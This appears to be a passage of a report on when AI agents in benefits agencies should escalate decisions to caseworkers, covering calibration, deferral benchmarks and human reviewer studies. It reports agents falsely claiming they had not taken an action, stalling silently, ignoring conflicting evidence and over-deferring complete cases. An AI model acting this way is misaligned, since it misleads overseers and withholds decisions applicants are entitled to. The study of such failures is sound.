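Disputes over small sums may never reach a caseworker. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, notes that rejecting a case makes no sense if it costs more than a random guess would. When both mistakes cost the same, an agent choosing between two answers is never more than 50 percent likely to be wrong, because it would otherwise switch answers. With the review costs above, the threshold passes 50 percent once L falls below about $89. An $80 dispute would therefore stay with the agent however unsure the agent was, even if $80 was the family's food budget for the week.

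### Whoever sets the loss makes policy

The formula doesn't give L, so someone has to decide how bad a wrongful denial is compared with a wrongful grant. That choice determines who gets a human decision. The table shows the results for the figures above and for the same figures reversed. It states both thresholds as the chance that a household is eligible, so they are on the same scale.

| Loss from a wrongful denial | Loss from a wrongful grant | Agent refuses alone if the chance of eligibility is below | Agent pays alone if the chance is above |
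|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $300 | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| $300 | $1,500 | 18.3% | 92.3% |

The law, the evidence and the model are the same in both rows, but the outcomes differ. A household with a 12 percent chance of being eligible goes to a caseworker in the first row but gets an automatic refusal in the second. A household with an 85 percent chance gets its money at once in the first row but waits for a review in the second.

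A state that cared only about its SNAP payment error rate, which doesn't count wrongful denials, would in effect set the loss from them at zero, so no refusal would be worth reviewing. Whoever enters these numbers, who may be a programmer or a vendor, is in effect setting policy on how much hardship the agency will accept to save money. Using a single loss value, L, also doesn't account for how much more a missed payment hurts some households than others.

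Some losses have an official price. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested AI systems on 100 invented American tax cases. They charged a system $270, the average American's cost of filing taxes, whenever it declined to answer and left the case to an expert. If it calculated too much tax, they charged it the excess. If it calculated too little, they charged it nothing unless the shortfall was more than both $5,000 and 10 percent of the tax due. Above those limits, they charged it 20 percent of the shortfall, based on the penalty in US law.

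A system that gave no wrong answers but left 53 cases to an expert cost an average of $143.10 per case, while one that got nine cases wrong and left only five to an expert cost $15.78. By this measure the second system was far better, but a tax authority might disagree, because the formula assigns no cost to a $4,000 underpayment. An agency that used these prices would be judging its system by the interests of a company that sells tax advice and pays for its own errors.

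### Learning when a person will do better

The calculation so far uses one error rate for all caseworkers and cases, but caseworkers are better at some questions than others. A method called learning to defer trains a system to predict when a person will do better than the machine. The version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector," which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert.

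Suppose an agent is wrong about 10 percent of foreign payslips and caseworkers are wrong about 20 percent. On excuses involving illness, the agent is wrong 8 percent of the time and caseworkers 1 percent. Under the 7.7 percent threshold, the agent would escalate both. But if each error costs $1,500, escalating a payslip raises the expected loss from $150 to $340, while escalating an excuse lowers it from $120 to $55. The agent should therefore escalate the excuse and decide the payslip itself, even though it is less sure about the payslip.

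The method can also train the model to cover people's weaknesses instead of minimizing its average error, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the benefit of doing so. An agency with specialists can also choose among them. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a system learned to send each image to whichever of three simulated experts was likely to recognize it, with a small penalty for each consultation. A benefits office could similarly send questions about self-employment income to one caseworker and medical evidence to another.

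In a benefits office, the method can waste information because it assumes that either the machine or the person decides. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an invented problem in which the machine has one clue and the expert has another, and neither clue alone is enough to find the right answer. The mother's case is similar if the agent has read three years of her payslips and the caseworker has spoken to her by phone, so they need to combine what they know.

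The training data are a more serious problem. The system has to learn from past cases with known answers, and agencies often discover a wrongful denial only if the person appeals. Most of the people whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud did not appeal in time. A system trained on those records would have treated many false accusations as correct decisions that needed no review.

### Do agents know when they are unsure?

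Both Chow's rule and learning to defer depend on a good estimate of the agent's chance of error. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right in about 90 percent of the cases where it is 90 percent confident. Chow assumed that the machine knew the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems and that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Shaikh proves that better calibration reduces costs more than a cleverer decision rule does, and that confident mistakes cause most of the trouble.

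If an agent underestimates its chance of error by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 7.7 percent is effectively 17.7 percent. A denial that actually has a 17 percent chance of being wrong would go out without review, at an expected loss of $255 instead of $115.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight language models decide when to escalate. Each model predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest canceled a hotel booking, and then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case. In most runs, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

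The results ranged from 53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which would act on information barely better than a coin toss, to more than 100 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which would have escalated most cases even with a source that was always right. A model's size and design did not predict its behavior. An agency that switched models could therefore drastically change its caseworkers' workload, even if its policy stayed the same.

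Without the accuracy figures, the models were overconfident in 66 percent of the combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to its actual 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on offensive comments. A benefits agency should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of judgment call.

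When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. Training a small model to calculate this trade-off raised its score to nearly 100 percent. But the small model still depended on the accuracy figure in its instructions. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from it. The training taught it to apply a rule for escalating, which is the easy part, but not to recognize its own mistakes.

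*AgentAbstain* tested recognition more directly. Each of its 263 pairs contained one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one with a reason to stop, such as conflicting records. A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so a model that always acted or always stopped would score zero. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, models completed 81 percent of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59 percent of the tasks where they should have stopped.

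Models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool (67 percent of pairs) and worst with conflicting evidence (28 percent). That weakness is a problem for benefits work, where payslips and bank statements often don't match. When the problem came to light during the task, in 74 percent of failures the agent had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on anyway.

In 18 percent of the tasks with a reason to stop, the agent stopped without refusing or asking a question. In a benefits office, this would leave the household waiting and the caseworker unaware that the case had stalled. In 2.6 percent, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. An agency can prevent the second failure by blocking the agent from using the tool that enters decisions until separate software has checked the case.

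More capable models aren't necessarily better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved on their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at stopping even as they completed more tasks. Agencies therefore need to repeat such tests with each new model.

### Missing facts

The closest test to benefits work comes from unemployment insurance. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department and used its training materials for the officials who decide claims. They wrote 250 questions. In 56 percent of them, they left out facts that an official would need, so the right answer was that the case was inconclusive.

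Four AI systems with access to the relevant law and guidance gave that answer only 15 percent of the time on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 8 percent of the time and declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The four systems were right 84 to 90 percent of the time on complete cases, so an agency that tested its agent only on complete files would have missed the problem.

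Detailed instructions to defer when facts were missing helped, but sometimes made models defer too often. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 raised its score from 30 to 90 percent on incomplete cases but dropped from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones, because it now withheld decisions it had enough facts to make. In a benefits office, this would needlessly delay applicants whose cases were complete.

Dividing the work into steps produced better results. In a method called SPEC, one agent lists everything the law requires for a decision. Another checks each item against the facts and quotes the passage that satisfies it. A third reviews both agents' work and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. The system may decide the claim only after that review. SPEC was right on 89 percent of both complete and incomplete cases. Merging the reviewing agent with the checking agent lowered the score on incomplete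 cases to 70 percent.

These results come from files with facts removed. Real files are messier, with vague statements and documents whose relevance is disputed. Gaps may also be more common in practice. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which officials sought more facts in 87 percent of unemployment claims. If all those claims were incomplete, systems that recognized only 15 percent of gaps would decide about 740 of every 1,000 claims too early.

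The study also distinguishes being confident from having enough facts. Calibration concerns how sure an agent should be given the file, but an official must also ask whether the file is good enough to decide on. An agent might be 95 percent sure, based on general patterns, that someone discharged from the hospital could have filed a form within eleven days, and it might be right about 95 percent of such people. The office would still have no evidence about this mother, and it could get some by asking her.

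Asking for more information is often better than deciding or escalating right away. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that refusing the mother would be wrong, so a review has an expected loss of $115. Asking for a doctor's note adds $15 in trouble and delay. If the note settles the case 70 percent of the time and the agent escalates the rest, the expected loss is 15 + 0.3 × 115, or about $50. With these figures, asking first is worthwhile if the note would settle more than 13 percent of cases.

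Whether agents ask users for missing information depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Agents that ask questions don't always ask about the right things. For *HiL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks with full information, but none solved more than 40 percent when they had to discover the gaps and ask a simulated colleague. OpenAI's models rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. An applicant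 might have to find another document for each irrelevant question.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. Agents uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that would change the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of similar facts that would not, so their questions targeted the relevant facts only slightly better than chance.

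Training can improve when and how agents ask questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The paper's training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which discourages asking by default. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

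An agent may break a rule even after getting good answers to its questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that, when a task's goal was unclear, giving agents the information they requested would raise the share of tasks completed by about 15 percentage points but hardly reduce violations of the task's constraints. An agent may know to ask what the user wants without suspecting that there is a restriction it hasn't seen.

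### When confidence is beside the point

Some decisions require judgment even when all the facts are known, such as choosing the date from which to restore the mother's benefits. An agent can be sure of the facts and the law and confidently choose the later date, but its chance of error, q, has no clear meaning when the rules allow either date.

An agency could define q by comparing the agent's choice with what caseworkers usually do. The agent might then be 95 percent confident that most caseworkers would choose the later date. But if the usual practice is too harsh, an agent that predicts it perfectly will never escalate the cases it harms. Officials enforced the Dutch all-or-nothing rule for years, so an agent trained on their decisions would have had good reason to be confident that they would enforce it again.

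Language models do seem to recognize obvious moral dilemmas. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked six models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The models escalated between 68 and 100 percent of these decisions, and information about accuracy made little difference. This is encouraging, but the dilemma was plain from the question. In the mother's case, the conflict appears as a date field on a form, and the study gives no evidence that a model would notice it.

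An agency can instead base the trigger on the type of decision. It could require escalation whenever the law uses the word "may" to give a choice and no official has adopted a policy for making it, regardless of the agent's confidence. Designers can identify many of these choices by reading the rules before the agent handles any cases.

An agent can't identify every case it should escalate, and deciding what to escalate is itself a use of discretion. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to escalate "unusual" excuses. The agent then has to decide whether eleven days of illness after a hospital stay is unusual. If it decides that the delay is ordinary, the caseworker never learns that there was a question. The agent has then decided the mother's case by sorting it, much as the Dutch tax system's selection rules determined which returns an official would see.

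A specific list of triggers moves discretion over when to escalate back to the designers, who can publish the list and defend it. A vague trigger leaves more of that discretion with the agent but can catch situations the designers missed.

### What the agent should hand over

If an agent reported only that it was "72 percent confident," the caseworker would have to start again. SPEC's output is more useful because it lists the legal requirements that lack support and the information that would fill each gap. An agent that has already written to the applicant or changed a record also needs to report this, or the caseworker may repeat a request or act on wrong information.

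For the mother, a good handover might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| The question | Was she too ill to file during the eleven days after she left the hospital? |
| Why the agent escalated | The policy doesn't specify what proof of illness at home is enough |
| Evidence found | The hospital letter, which covers only the stay, and her own statement about the eleven days |
| What is missing | A doctor's note, or any other evidence about the eleven days |
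| Steps already taken | The agent asked her for a note a week ago and has had no reply |
| Linked decisions | The agent treated the hospital week as exceptional when it excused the stay. Leaving that week out of her income would put her at $420, over the $400 limit |
| What happens meanwhile | Her benefits remain cut off |

The linked decisions let the caseworker keep the answers about her excuse and her income consistent. The last row shows that a delay has consequences. Each item should also link to the original document, so the caseworker can read the hospital letter and not just the agent's description of it.

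An agent must also admit what it failed to resolve. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) proposes measuring this by taking the cases with conflicting information that an agent got wrong and counting how often its final answer acknowledged any remaining uncertainty. An agency could apply the same measure to its handovers by leaving known gaps in test files.

It is less clear whether the handover should include the agent's preferred answer. A recommendation can save time, but it may influence a caseworker who is supposed to judge the case independently.

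### Letting fixed rules decide

Another approach limits how much an agent can decide. In a hybrid design, fixed rules determine the outcome and a language model only talks with the applicant. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish prototype of this kind, based on official Covid-19 guidance.

The rules determine which question comes next and which answers are allowed. The user can reply in ordinary language, and the model translates the reply into one of the allowed answers. When the prototype asked whether a user lived with the infected person, it interpreted "No way, it is my neighbor" as "No." It displays each interpretation so that the user can correct it. If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the user has to confirm that answer before the rules can use it.

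The same group is applying the approach to grants for students with disabilities. The Danish guideline allows the agency to ask for more medical information and requires it to set a deadline. The group's model of these rules assigns both steps to a case manager, and the software can't skip them. Escalation is therefore part of the procedure and doesn't depend on how confident the language model is.

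The remaining weakness is the translation of what a person says into answers the rules can use. The rules reject an answer of the wrong type, such as a word where they need a date, but can't detect a valid answer that misrepresents what the person meant. The prototype's language component also gives no confidence score that the system could use to decide when to escalate a doubtful interpretation. The researchers have not yet tested the design with caseworkers or real applicants, and people find rule models with more than 20 or 30 steps hard to follow.

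Designers also have to be careful about which questions they let the model translate. To record when the mother entered and left the hospital, the model only has to recognize dates. But to record whether she had a good reason for reporting late, it has to turn "I could barely get out of bed" into a yes or a no, which means deciding what counts as good cause while appearing only to fill in a form. A safer design would record her words and assign the question of good cause to an official, as the Danish model does with the deadline.

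The tax systems that Jurayj and colleagues tested divide the work similarly. A language model translates the facts of a case into a small program, and conventional software runs it to calculate the tax. If the program fails to run, the case goes to an expert, so escalation doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own reliability. When OpenAI's o3 model calculated the tax directly, it got 56 of 100 cases right and 44 wrong. When it wrote programs instead, it got 75 right and 15 wrong and left 10 to an expert.

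The researchers also tried accepting an answer only if two separate attempts agreed. With the tax law already translated by hand, a single attempt by GPT-4.1 produced 87 correct answers, 8 errors and 5 referrals to an expert. Requiring agreement reduced errors to 5, but it also reduced correct answers to 81 and raised referrals to 14. The model made the remaining five errors in both attempts, much as Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its wrongful refusals in every attempt. The tax cases were also written to be unambiguous, so the test never required the system to notice that a word such as "reasonable" needed a person's judgment.

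## What human reviewers do with escalated cases

When an agent escalates the mother's case, a caseworker receives her file, the agent's notes and perhaps its proposed answer. The caseworker may read the hospital letter and judge the eleven days independently, or may glance at the proposal and approve it, but in both cases the decision is issued under an official's name.

Most research on this question involves risk scores and simple recommendations, many of which predate AI agents. In some offices reviewers corrected a faulty system, while in others they followed bad advice or overrode good advice.

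### Following advice that fits

Besides automation bias, people who review a machine's work risk selective adherence, which means following its advice mainly when it fits what they already believe.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of performance that contradicted other evidence. They were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

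The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence, so the evidence of selective adherence in this work comes from members of the public, not officials. The experiment took place soon after the childcare-benefit scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

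Police officers did show a similar pattern. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing, Dutch officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers with good judgment could therefore reject bad recommendations, but prejudice could also lead officers to reject fair ones.

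In a benefits office, a caseworker who distrusts people with irregular pay might approve an agent's refusal in a minute and spend half an hour looking for problems in a proposed payment. The agency's records would show that a person had reviewed both.

### Overseers of a biased system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would resist a system that they knew could discriminate. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants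 had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" system that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often. Professionals who chose alone favored women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

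Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. This influence was weak, but it still reversed the direction of the gender bias. Money may have influenced their choices, because most participants would have earned more by following either system than they did by choosing for themselves. A caseworker whose manager watches the payment error rate could face a similar conflict between fairness and the measured result.

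In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for families reported to its child-welfare hotline. Hotline staff used the score to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault caused some database searches to return zeros in place of the family's real history, so some scores were wrong. The county discovered the fault only later.

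De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and analyzed 11,802 reports. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited these families accepted more than half of the ones with mistakenly low scores for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The staff had apparently noticed real problems that the score missed.

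Staff were less successful when the score was too high. The software labeled the highest-risk reports "mandatory," which meant that staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff corrected some mistaken labels, but they still investigated 57 percent of the reports labeled by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports with the label. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

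The study is limited because many of the errors were small and even a correctly calculated score only estimates risk. But the participants were trained employees handling real reports of abuse, so the result is more relevant to government work than one from a laboratory task would be.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green found three approaches to oversight and objected to all of them.

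| What the document emphasizes | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the limits by adding a reviewer who approves everything |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People are bad at judging when to follow an algorithm and when to override it |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't improve decisions |

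Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected an algorithm's advice, but many did so to detain people it had recommended for release. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable. Allegheny County, for example, said its score would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to stop it.

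Green acknowledged that the Allegheny staff had overridden many errors, but thought most of the evidence suggested that people can't be relied on to catch an algorithm's errors. That evidence included a lot of research on other tasks, such as flying aircraft, so it doesn't establish that caseworkers would fail, but it is a reason not to assume they would succeed. Green proposed requiring an agency to show in writing that its algorithm is appropriate and that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency used the system. For an AI agent, this would mean testing whether caseworkers catch its mistakes before relying on them to do so.

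### Field experiments since 2025

Two newer experiments in child protection had encouraging results. *Better Together?* (2025) covered 4,681 families. The teams that decide which families to investigate could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of these families. They were free to ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions, and access to it improved outcomes for children.

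*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

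Both experiments compared officials who had a score with officials who didn't. They show that advice can improve an official's decisions, but they are weaker evidence that officials can catch bad advice, which is what an agency needs from someone reviewing an AI agent's work.

Other officials made little use of their scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, partly because the tool lacked knowledge of the context. They did not object to such tools on principle. This could be a problem for AI agents that escalate cases when they are unsure, because they will mostly send reviewers mid-range estimates, which these caseworkers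 tended to ignore.

Officials can also accept a prediction and then act on it in an unexpected way. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, to shift effort toward people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed how they worked, but not in the way the program intended. An agency would have missed this if it had measured only whether its staff believed the predictions.

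### Why the results differ

Reviewers can correct a system's error only if they have information that the system lacks. The Allegheny staff had information from the call and could open the original records, including the entries that the software had misread. In the European Commission's experiment, the professionals saw only the same few characteristics that the generic system used, so they had little basis except their own preferences for rejecting its advice. A caseworker who reads only an agent's summary of the mother's file is in much the same position.

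The Allegheny tool displayed a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. An AI agent's handover increases the risk that staff won't check the records, because a clear page of prose is much easier to read than a stack of payslips. In-Mind's research overview *Human oversight of AI* notes that people find it hard to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced.

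Time and training also affect how much reviewers rely on automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize earlier research that found people rely on it more when they are short of time or the task is complex. The Allegheny staff had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

People also show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. AI may weaken that expectation. In a survey experiment with 190 traffic police officers, the use of AI reduced officers' sense of discretion, which made them feel less accountable. The experiment did not measure the quality of their decisions. But if reviewers who feel less accountable also check less carefully, their reviews could gradually become less useful without any change in the rules.

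Reviewers' decisions also depend on which mistakes bring blame. A caseworker who approves an agent's wrong proposal can point to the agent, but one who overrides a correct proposal has to take the blame alone. Blame can also encourage overrides when one outcome is much more visible. A judge may face public anger for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, but few people notice when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. This may help to explain why judges so often overrode advice to release.

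Because SNAP's payment error rate doesn't count wrongful denials, caseworkers have a reason to question proposed payments more than proposed denials. Requiring a supervisor's signature for every override would add to the pressure to agree, although the Allegheny staff still declined to investigate about a third of the reports labeled mandatory.

### When review adds errors

In-Mind reports that human oversight can introduce mistakes into results that were accurate or fair. A reviewer therefore has to correct more errors than he or she creates. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

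d × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose the agent is wrong in 10 percent of 12,000 escalated cases, and reviewers correct 60 percent of its errors but spoil 4 percent of its correct proposals. They fix 720 cases and spoil 432, so review leaves the agency with 288 fewer errors. Now suppose a better agent is wrong in only 5 percent of the cases. At the same rates, reviewers fix 360 cases and spoil 456, which leaves the agency with 96 more errors than it would have had without review.

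The more accurate the agent is, therefore, the more selectively the agency must escalate cases, or the better its reviewers must be. Even imperfect reviewers can help if the agency sends them only the kinds of cases the agent often gets wrong.

The agency also needs to know which way its reviewers tend to err, as well as how often they are right, because some errors do more harm than others. In the escalation example, a wrongful denial causes a loss of $1,500 and a wrongful grant a loss of $300. If the 360 corrections all reversed denials and the 456 new errors were all grants, the review would prevent $540,000 of harm and cause $136,800. If reviewers tended to err toward refusal, the review could instead cause more harm than it prevented.

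Like the escalation formula, this calculation doesn't work for choices without a right answer, such as the date from which to restore the mother's benefits.

### How much time each case gets

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 cases a month, its agent escalates 12 percent of them, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The agency then needs:

12,000 × 20 minutes = 240,000 minutes, or 4,000 hours

4,000 ÷ 130 = 30.8

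If each reviewer has 130 hours a month for casework, the agency needs 31 reviewers. With only 15, it has 1,950 hours a month, which leaves it with three basic options.

| What the agency does with 15 reviewers | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews every escalated case | Each case gets 9.75 minutes |
| Keeps reviews at 20 minutes | Staff finish 5,850 cases a month, and 6,150 join a backlog |
| Escalates fewer cases | The escalation rate has to fall from 12 percent to 5.85 percent |

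The backlog would reach 36,900 cases after six months, which is more than six months' work. If the mother's benefits stay cut off while she waits, she would be better off with a quick decision in her favor than with a careful one six months later. Escalating fewer cases avoids the backlog but leaves more judgment calls with the agent, including some that the agency had thought a person should make.

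Shorter reviews are the easiest option to hide, because every file still has a reviewer's name on it. In the earlier escalation example, a review cost $40 and caseworkers had a 5 percent error rate, so reviewing a proposed denial had an expected loss of $115. If a shorter review costs $30 but doubles the error rate to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to 30 + 0.10 × 1,500, or $180. Each review then saves the agency $10 but adds $75 of expected harm to applicants. Managers who measure only how many cases each reviewer closes will see this as an improvement.

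Twenty minutes may also be too low an estimate. If an agency bases it on caseworkers' past average, that average will include many easy files that the agent now handles alone. Escalated cases are more likely to have conflicting documents or require a call to the applicant.

### Fewer staff and longer applications

Some officials doubt that government can afford this much review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

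The department oversees SNAP, but Rojas was not talking about benefits decisions, which the law still reserves for state civil servants. He said agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has strong risk management and has analyzed its networks. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop. Rojas's remark is therefore evidence of pressure on staffing, not of a plan to let agents decide who gets food assistance.

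His alternative would also suit some tasks better than others. If an agent reports back after sorting documents, an employee can still refile a misplaced letter, but a family whose benefits it cut off may have gone without food before anyone reads the report.

The public has also started to use AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for "flooding," a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a public service. Across 11 jurisdictions, they found 84 potential cases, nine of them in benefits and social protection. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

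In almost all the cases, people used a language model to write text and then submitted it themselves. In Germany, some social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the researchers included a case only if an official or another credible source had already linked it to AI. They describe the strain so far as moderate. Extra demand isn't necessarily bad, since some of it comes from people who were always entitled to help but found the forms too difficult.

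Still, if requests become both more numerous and longer, the effects on reviewers' workload multiply. If the invented agency received 20 percent more cases and each review took 25 percent longer, it would need 47 reviewers to cover 6,000 hours of work a month, up from 4,000 hours. Its 15 reviewers would have about eight minutes for each case instead of the 25 needed.

In a quarter of the 84 cases, the government responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step such as detecting forged certificates. In 17 percent, it made requests harder to submit. This can work quickly, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that it deters poorer and less digitally literate people more than others. An agency could therefore protect its reviewers' time by keeping out some of the people who most need a careful review.

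### How reviewers lose skill

Even with enough time, reviewers may get worse at the job. Green cites research from as early as 1983 showing that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. An AI agent that handles every ordinary case could have this effect on caseworkers.

A caseworker who sees only difficult files may lose their sense of what is normal. Suppose 95 percent of all excuses for late reports are true, but only 70 percent of those the agent escalates are. After a year of escalated cases, the caseworker may think applicants lie far more often than they do. That belief would be roughly right for the escalated cases as a group, but it could harm the mother if the agent escalated her case only because the policy didn't specify what proof of illness was enough.

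The Allegheny staff had done the work before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterward would have caught as many errors. If newer reviewers are less skilled, an agency may not notice for years, because at first most of its reviewers will have learned the work before the agent arrived.

How fast such skills decline in a benefits office is uncertain. The child-welfare studies followed staff for months or a few years after they began receiving scores, and in all of them staff still decided cases themselves. The results may not apply to an office where an agent has decided most cases for a decade.

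### Sampling routine cases

An agency can keep its reviewers in practice by giving them some ordinary cases. In the example, the agent decides on its own 88,000 cases a month. If caseworkers also decided a random 1 percent of these from the original documents, at 12 minutes each, the work would take 176 hours a month, or less than one and a half full-time jobs. The sample would also help the agency measure the agent's errors.

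Practice on ordinary cases is useful only if caseworkers decide the cases themselves. If they look for errors in files the agent has already approved, they practice checking rather than deciding. New staff probably need many more ordinary cases than experienced staff do, perhaps several months of them before they review any of the agent's work.

Practice without feedback may also reinforce bad habits. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of its study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A benefits office could tell caseworkers when a doctor's note later confirmed an excuse they had rejected, or how their income forecasts compared with what families actually earned.

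### Hiding the agent's proposal

Another option is to withhold the agent's answer until the caseworker has recorded their own. The caseworker would get the documents, the question and a list of what is missing. If the two answers differed, the caseworker could reconsider and explain the final choice, or a second caseworker could decide.

Hiding the agent's answer prevents a caseworker from copying it, but the rest of the handover can still reveal it. A note that the mother "has provided no proof" of her illness suggests a different answer from a note that the hospital letter "supports her account." Links to the original documents help only if the caseworker has time to open them.

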